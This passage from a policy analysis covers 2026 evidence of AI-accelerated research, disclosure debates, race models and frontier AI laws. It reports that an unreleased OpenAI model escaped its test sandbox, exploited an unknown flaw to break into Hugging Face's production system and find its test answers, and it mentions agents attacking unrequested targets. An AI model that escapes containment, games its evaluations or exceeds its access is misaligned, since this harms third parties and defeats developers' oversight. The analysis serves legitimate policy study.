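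METR offered two explanations for why the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the pooled figure the less reliable of the two. There is not enough public data to decide between these explanations.

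People also dispute the shape of the curve, because Mythos Preview was a large jump, and a single jump can make a steady trend look like acceleration. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and thought the best fit was a jump at Mythos followed by a moderate acceleration, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). dprkay accepted that METR's data count against a jump alone. The difference between a jump and an acceleration matters for forecasting because a jump from training a bigger model might not happen again soon, whereas a steeper slope could mean that the feedback has begun.

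METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's August claim of "less than 2" was about how much AI had sped up its research, so the claim could have been correct while the company's models were improving at about twice the old rate.

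The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either, which makes it less likely that they found only what they were looking for.

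### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

On the same day, METR agreed with the August report, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July, the last date the report covered, was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

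Anthropic told prospective investors that week, in a share-sale filing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" favours her reading, because a company that expects to reach twice the earlier rate does not have to wait until the measurement is certain. Someone who trusts the pooled figure of 1.4 could still reasonably say that Anthropic has not crossed the threshold.

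The public learned of the possible crossing sixteen weeks after 15 July. At twice the earlier pace, sixteen weeks brings as much progress as about seven months did before. Part of the delay came from late disclosure, since the private August report already described a factor above 2 as plausible. The rest was the time METR needed to examine the evidence, which is hard to avoid in an outside check.

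### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. One condition for a trusted assessor is the right to say what the evidence holder withheld, and this arrangement meets it.

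Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing a detailed account of what speeds up its research could help rivals speed up too and bring a takeoff closer. Withholding the material also protects a commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it would have helped a competitor. Anthropic had mixed incentives over the size of the figure, since rapid progress might attract both investors and regulators.

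METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. That conclusion matters most for takeoff, because a one-time doubling is much less dangerous than a rate that keeps doubling. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can check the curve of past progress much more easily than the reasoning about what comes next.

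METR had unusually broad access, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Publishing all the evidence might therefore have started a long argument about what it meant. It would also have let economists and other outsiders with different training suggest interpretations that neither team had considered.

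### Whether a company could keep a takeoff secret

A company can benefit from a model without releasing it. If the model does research well, the company can run many copies and use the results to train a better one, while the public sees only an older or weaker product. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that companies run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do, so they can get more out of even a public model.

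Hiding the work may also be fairly easy. Anthropic pointed out in June that training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the chips they need are general-purpose. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Companies also have a strong motive to hide a takeoff, because announcing one would alert their rivals and invite governments to intervene. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know the details, so fewer could disclose them.

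One objection is that AI companies need money, which gives them a reason to be open. They sell their best models to pay for chips, and investors and recruits want to hear about progress. Anthropic was selling shares when it told investors that its threshold might be close. It also invited METR in, though nobody paid it to and apparently nobody forced it to.

The lead of unreleased models over public ones also looks small so far. dprkay notes that two of the unreleased models on METR's graph are only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models from the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate of 29 points a year. Mowshowitz argues that one needs the internal models to see the acceleration clearly, but including them raised the estimate only from about 1.7, in the document Anthropic published with a recent Haiku model, to about 1.9, so an attentive outsider could already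 have guessed that something had changed.

These objections are reassuring about 2026 but less so about a later stage. A three-week lead on a general index can hide a larger lead on research tasks, as Model 2's scores suggest. The money argument also weakens if a company comes to believe that its research is worth more than the revenue from selling its best model. And a lead matters more as progress speeds up. If a company's research is running four times as fast, keeping a model to itself for six months hides two years of progress at the old pace.

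Total secrecy seems unlikely, because a large company has many employees who could leak, and California's law requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. But an official who reads those summaries, or a colleague who hears a rumour, may not be free to tell anyone else. Partial secrecy is a more realistic danger. The public would then know that AI was speeding up research but would not learn by how much until months later.

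### What outsiders could still infer

Outsiders who cannot see a takeoff's causes can look for its effects. In an August 2026 METR study, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI had sped them up. Such records are hard for one company to control because people have an incentive to announce a proof or patch a software flaw. However, they only reflect what models do outside the companies, so a takeoff confined to a company's own research would barely appear in them.

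Unusually large improvements between a company's public models might be another sign that it is keeping back its best systems, because each release would be derived from a stronger unreleased one. Observers could also compare the revenue and computing costs in company accounts with the models on sale. A company that spends far more on compute than its products seem to need may be running a lot of research, or it may have bought the compute too early.

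Companies' own statements are easier to find but harder to compare. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026), Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance that Google would report crossing one by late 2027 at about 30%. That forecast depends on both whether Google's research will speed up enough and whether the company will say so. Anthropic's wording in August shows how much the two answers can differ when the true figure is close to the threshold.

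## Whether published AI signals have speeded a response, and what each view recommends

AI companies published some takeoff signals in 2026, and within six months employees, governments and the companies themselves had taken steps to slow or control AI. This is an early test of whether publishing such signals speeds up a response, but a messy one, because alarming incidents came to light over the same period and many people were responding to both.

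### Six months of evidence and responses

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude does | New evidence of acceleration |
| About 21 July | A model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | Incident |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI | Acceleration, a week after the break-in |
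| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training | Incidents |
| 12–13 September | Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress | Both |
| 20 September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models until 1 October | Incident |
| 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for control of the most advanced models | Incidents first, then pace |
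| 28 September | Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers warned of an "intelligence explosion" | Acceleration |
| 29 September | Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House | Unclear |
| 5 November | METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before | New evidence of acceleration |
| 9 November | France published the Paris Call on AI safety | Unclear |
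| 30 November | Anthropic announced a waiting period before new models may help to build their successors | Acceleration |
| 30 November | Britain's prime minister proposed an international agreement on human control of AI | Mainly acceleration |

### What followed incidents

*硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes the July break-in. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's production system, where it could find the answers to its test. METR investigated and published a report on 26 August.

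OpenAI announced its first pause about four weeks after the break-in. It covered some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing this kind of training after the incidents. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the second pause lasted eleven days and came after a research model gained limited internet access.

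These were the quickest responses of the year, and probably among the most expensive. A company that sees its own model misbehave knows roughly what to repair and can act alone, much as a health ministry can send a team to one district. A figure for the speed of research doesn't point to a fault in the same way, and it gives one company little reason to stop if its rivals continue.

The incidents were more open than most takeoff signals. The break-in had an outside victim, so OpenAI could not easily have kept it private, and METR's report let outsiders study it. But OpenAI had the evidence before anyone else, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have paused without the publicity.

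Governments also put the incidents first. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders mention AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access" before adding that scientists and executives are warning about the pace of development. They cite no figures on acceleration, so their second reason was the testimony of people who had seen the evidence rather than the evidence itself. Famine donors similarly responded more readily to deaths and malnutrition in 2011 than to forecasts of rainfall.

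The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A threshold that governments agreed on in advance could do for AI what the 1% rule did for asteroids, but the leaders did not propose a number. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

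### What followed the acceleration figures

The September white paper made the most direct use of published data. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hinton, who won the Turing Award. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they cited evidence that AI does a growing share of research at both companies. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes a few weeks. They also listed reasons this might not happen, including limited computing power and diminishing returns.

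Some of those authors could already see the internal data, and this problem affects most of the responses. Anthropic's staff did not need to read the company's June article to learn how fast their own work was going. Publication could only have informed outsiders and made insiders aware that outsiders knew.

METR's November report is a better test because it has a precise date and comes from an outside body. Mowshowitz says it persuaded many people that fully automated research could arrive sooner than they had thought. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the finding alongside calls by Anthropic's chief executive to slow down.

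Twenty-five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced limits on its own model development. Parekh (2026) describes them in *AI*, a newsletter that relays Reuters' reporting. Anthropic must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model, one of the most capable, to help improve the next one. It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

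The timing suggests that publication helped. But Anthropic had seen METR's evidence before the public did and had been arguing for slower progress since September, so it might have announced the same limits anyway.

The waiting period is also short, at 14 days. Suppose a company would otherwise finish a new frontier model every 120 days. If all progress stopped during the wait, 14 days would slow the company by about 10%. The 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive proposes for the law would slow it by 33 to 43%, and a 120-day wait would halve its pace. The real effect would be smaller, because older models and human researchers would keep working during the wait.

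Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned on the same day that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law.

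The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) came four days after METR's report. Governments rarely draft and agree on a joint text that quickly, so the report probably did not prompt the call.

### Where the two causes cannot be separated

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' July statement, warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. It does not mention incidents. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

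Huxiu nevertheless describes the break-in a week earlier as the trigger. Collecting signatures at several rival companies probably took longer than a week, so the incident may have added names to an existing effort. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatures on the first day, which later rose to 1,171.

The signatories already knew what was happening in their own companies but, like the mountaineers, could not be sure what the others would do. They had no assurance that their rivals would slow down too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

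In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly builds AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which many AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. The two reasons depend on each other, since faster progress matters more if the models misbehave, so it may not be possible to say which one moved him.

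It is even harder to tell whether the White House accord was a response to published warnings. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord also includes a pledge to work with outside evaluators, which Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence" and an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", which does not read like a response to a warning.

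If effective action means a binding limit on takeoff, the response lag has not ended. Almost six months passed between Anthropic's June figures and its own waiting period. Progress was running at roughly twice its earlier pace, so those months brought about as much progress as a year would have before.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk about auditors "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims are too vague to be proved or disproved and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks the most urgent need is much more concrete evidence from both companies and outside investigators.

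She wants those investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they would not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. She gives three benefits:

- Companies could copy one another's safety methods. Researchers at rival companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they learn mostly from what is public.
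- Scientists outside the industry could help to set standards. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they gain much less than company staff do from moving fast.
- Everyone could judge the evaluators. A company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one if the evaluator had to show its work.

The third benefit addresses a problem with trusted assessors seen at L'Aquila, where residents had a reassuring verdict and nothing to check it against. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its code and the prompts it gave to AI models. But Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

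Readers can still overlook published evidence, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points to a passage in Anthropic's August risk report, which disclosed that the company's filters against biological weapons had not covered the chats for eleven months. Most news coverage led on Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Most of the public conversation missed the disclosure about the filters, as astronomers missed the public observations of asteroid 1997 XF11.

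### Anthropic's case for showing it to evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company will not publish everything. Some information, such as details of computing power and training, would be "useful to malicious actors" or is "commercially sensitive". Anthropic instead gives employee-like access to outside evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess.

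Anthropic and Cotra both want outside investigators with deep access, and both expect some redactions. They differ over how much an evaluator should be able to show. Most of the key evidence in METR's November report is redacted, so the report falls well short of what Cotra is asking for.

The argument for secrecy is also stronger for methods than for measurements of progress. Details of how to bypass a model's safeguards or speed up research could help criminals or careless rivals. A finding that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before may encourage others to try to do the same, but it doesn't show them how. Such measurements are also what the public most needs to know.

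### Reports to governments first

Several proposals would give officials evidence that the public would not see, or would see later. Hinton and his co-authors want governments to have greater visibility into the automation of AI research, mandatory incident reports, and ways to pause some work. They consider this urgent because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes a joint congressional committee on automated AI research.

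The case for telling governments first resembles the case for telling bank supervisors first. A government can do things that readers of a report can't, such as requiring every company to slow down at once. However, officials mostly lack powers over an AI takeoff equivalent to those supervisors already have over banks, and nobody has prepared a backstop.

Officials who have the powers may still not use them. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the American vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In June's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If he is right, confidential reports might shorten the disclosure lag without shortening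 the decision lag.

Governments may also be competitors. An official who learns in confidence that a foreign company's research has doubled in speed may respond by helping domestic companies go faster. Shared reporting between governments reduces that danger a little. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes American steps towards an incident hotline with China, but such a hotline would not necessarily carry news of faster research.

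### Doubts that disclosure binds anyone

Sceptics think the focus on evidence lets companies keep deciding for themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown.

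Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, writes in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) that "private AI companies cannot be trusted to police themselves". He wants binding oversight, immediate limits on AI that improves AI, and investment in hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China. He also warns governments against shielding the companies from lawsuits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

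The year's events give the sceptics considerable support, because every limit that a company accepted was voluntary and most were short. Anthropic waits 14 days, while its chief executive recommends at least 60 for every company. But the pauses also show that companies will sometimes stop without a law, and Amodei's November essay proposes legislation on five points: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing in general. That does not look like an attempt to avoid regulation, though a leading company may find some rules easier to comply with than its rivals do.

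Others are not yet convinced that anyone should slow down. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes mixed reactions from policymakers to Amodei's first essay. The economics blog Noahpinion calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the pacing debate, and has published researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, on whether the danger justifies slowing down.

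### Whether speed-up figures feed a race

A company that learns its rival is pulling ahead may cut corners to catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives a simple model of this worry. Each team has a random capability between 0 and 1 and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care. If it is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

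A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and both know that the leader is ahead by a gap *d*. If the leader chooses care *s*, the other team can win only by reducing its own care to just under *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It stays back as long as

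*s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses care of *d*/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. A leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions. Solving the two-team case for different kinds of knowledge gives these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
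| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In the smallest version of their model, shown in the table, the danger rises when teams learn their own strength, because strong and weak teams then behave differently. AI companies already know their own strength, so publishing it would move them from the second row to the third, where the danger is no higher on average and is lower if they care less about losing.

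The model leaves out one effect that favours Anthropic's position, which is that published methods help a laggard catch up. If the leader is 0.4 ahead with an enmity of 1, it chooses a care level of 0.4. If its published methods halve the lead, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Publishing only the size of the lead would not change it. This fits the distinction between publishing measurements and publishing methods, although a real company could respond to a worrying measurement by spending more on chips, which the model does not allow.

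The difficulty affects each recommendation differently:

- Cotra's proposal is safest where it covers safety methods and measurements of speed. It is riskiest where an evaluator would have to explain which techniques made the research faster.
- Anthropic's arrangement protects those techniques, but a company that decides its own redactions can also protect things that would not help a rival at all.
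- Reports to governments keep companies ignorant of one another, which does not lower the danger in this model, and may start a race between states instead.
- Binding limits change the race itself. If a rule forced both teams to take care of at least 0.5, the chance of disaster could not exceed 50% whatever they knew.

Amodei writes in his November essay that a leading company can pull others towards good safety practices, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

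### Whether markets react first

Investors can respond to a published figure within minutes, while governments took months to respond to any of the evidence in 2026. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence of why investors bought, but it shows how quickly they act.

The comparison with banks is less alarming than it looks, because a run can destroy a bank, but a fall in an AI company's share price does not make its models more dangerous. A rise is more worrying, since it lets the company raise money more cheaply and buy more chips, which speed up the research that impressed investors.

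Companies may exaggerate their speed-up for the same reason. Outside measurement helps because an evaluator that owns no shares gains nothing from a high figure. Publishing the evaluator's evidence would also help investors and scientists spot inflated figures.

When evidence is confidential, officials and evaluators who know the true rate of progress before the public does could profit by trading on it. Companies can reduce that risk by banning such trading, and Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding shares is a partial answer. The longer the evidence stays confidential, the more valuable it becomes and the more the market reacts when it comes out. Publishing on a fixed schedule, as statistical agencies do with inflation figures, would avoid much of this problem for Cotra's proposal and Anthropic's. Enforcing the sceptics' binding limits would require some confidential reporting, so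 they would also have this problem.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union already require some disclosure, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

| Law | What the public gets | What officials get | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety frameworks, and summaries of risk assessments for new models | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use, about every three months, and incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
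| New York, RAISE Act | Safety frameworks | Incident reports | 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act and its code of practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so.

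None of these state laws requires a company to publish how much AI speeds up its research. California's law centers on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in ways such as helping to make weapons or escaping its developer's control. Faster research alone does not count, and a company might mention it only in its confidential summaries to the state.

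Even the Hugging Face break-in may not have met California's definition of a critical incident. Nobody was hurt, and most of the definition requires an injury or a catastrophe. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in met each of those conditions.

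California's law could help with a hidden takeoff in two ways. It protects employees who tell the authorities about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, which would cover a researcher who saw a takeoff coming. It also lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework. If a company's framework sets a threshold for accelerated research and the steps it will take on crossing it, that promise becomes enforceable, which DuPont's 1975 promise never was. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, and a company can avoid the fine by writing a vaguer framework.

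The EU comes closest to covering takeoff signals. Its AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice (2025) explains how to comply. It lists loss of control among the risks that every signatory must assess, and the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. Signatories must also estimate when they will build models that reach their next risk tier. The Commission's AI Office receives these estimates in full, while the public may get only a summary.

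However, the Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. Its preamble suggests that a model a company uses only internally, without affecting products or people's rights, may fall outside the rules. That exception would matter most for models like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.
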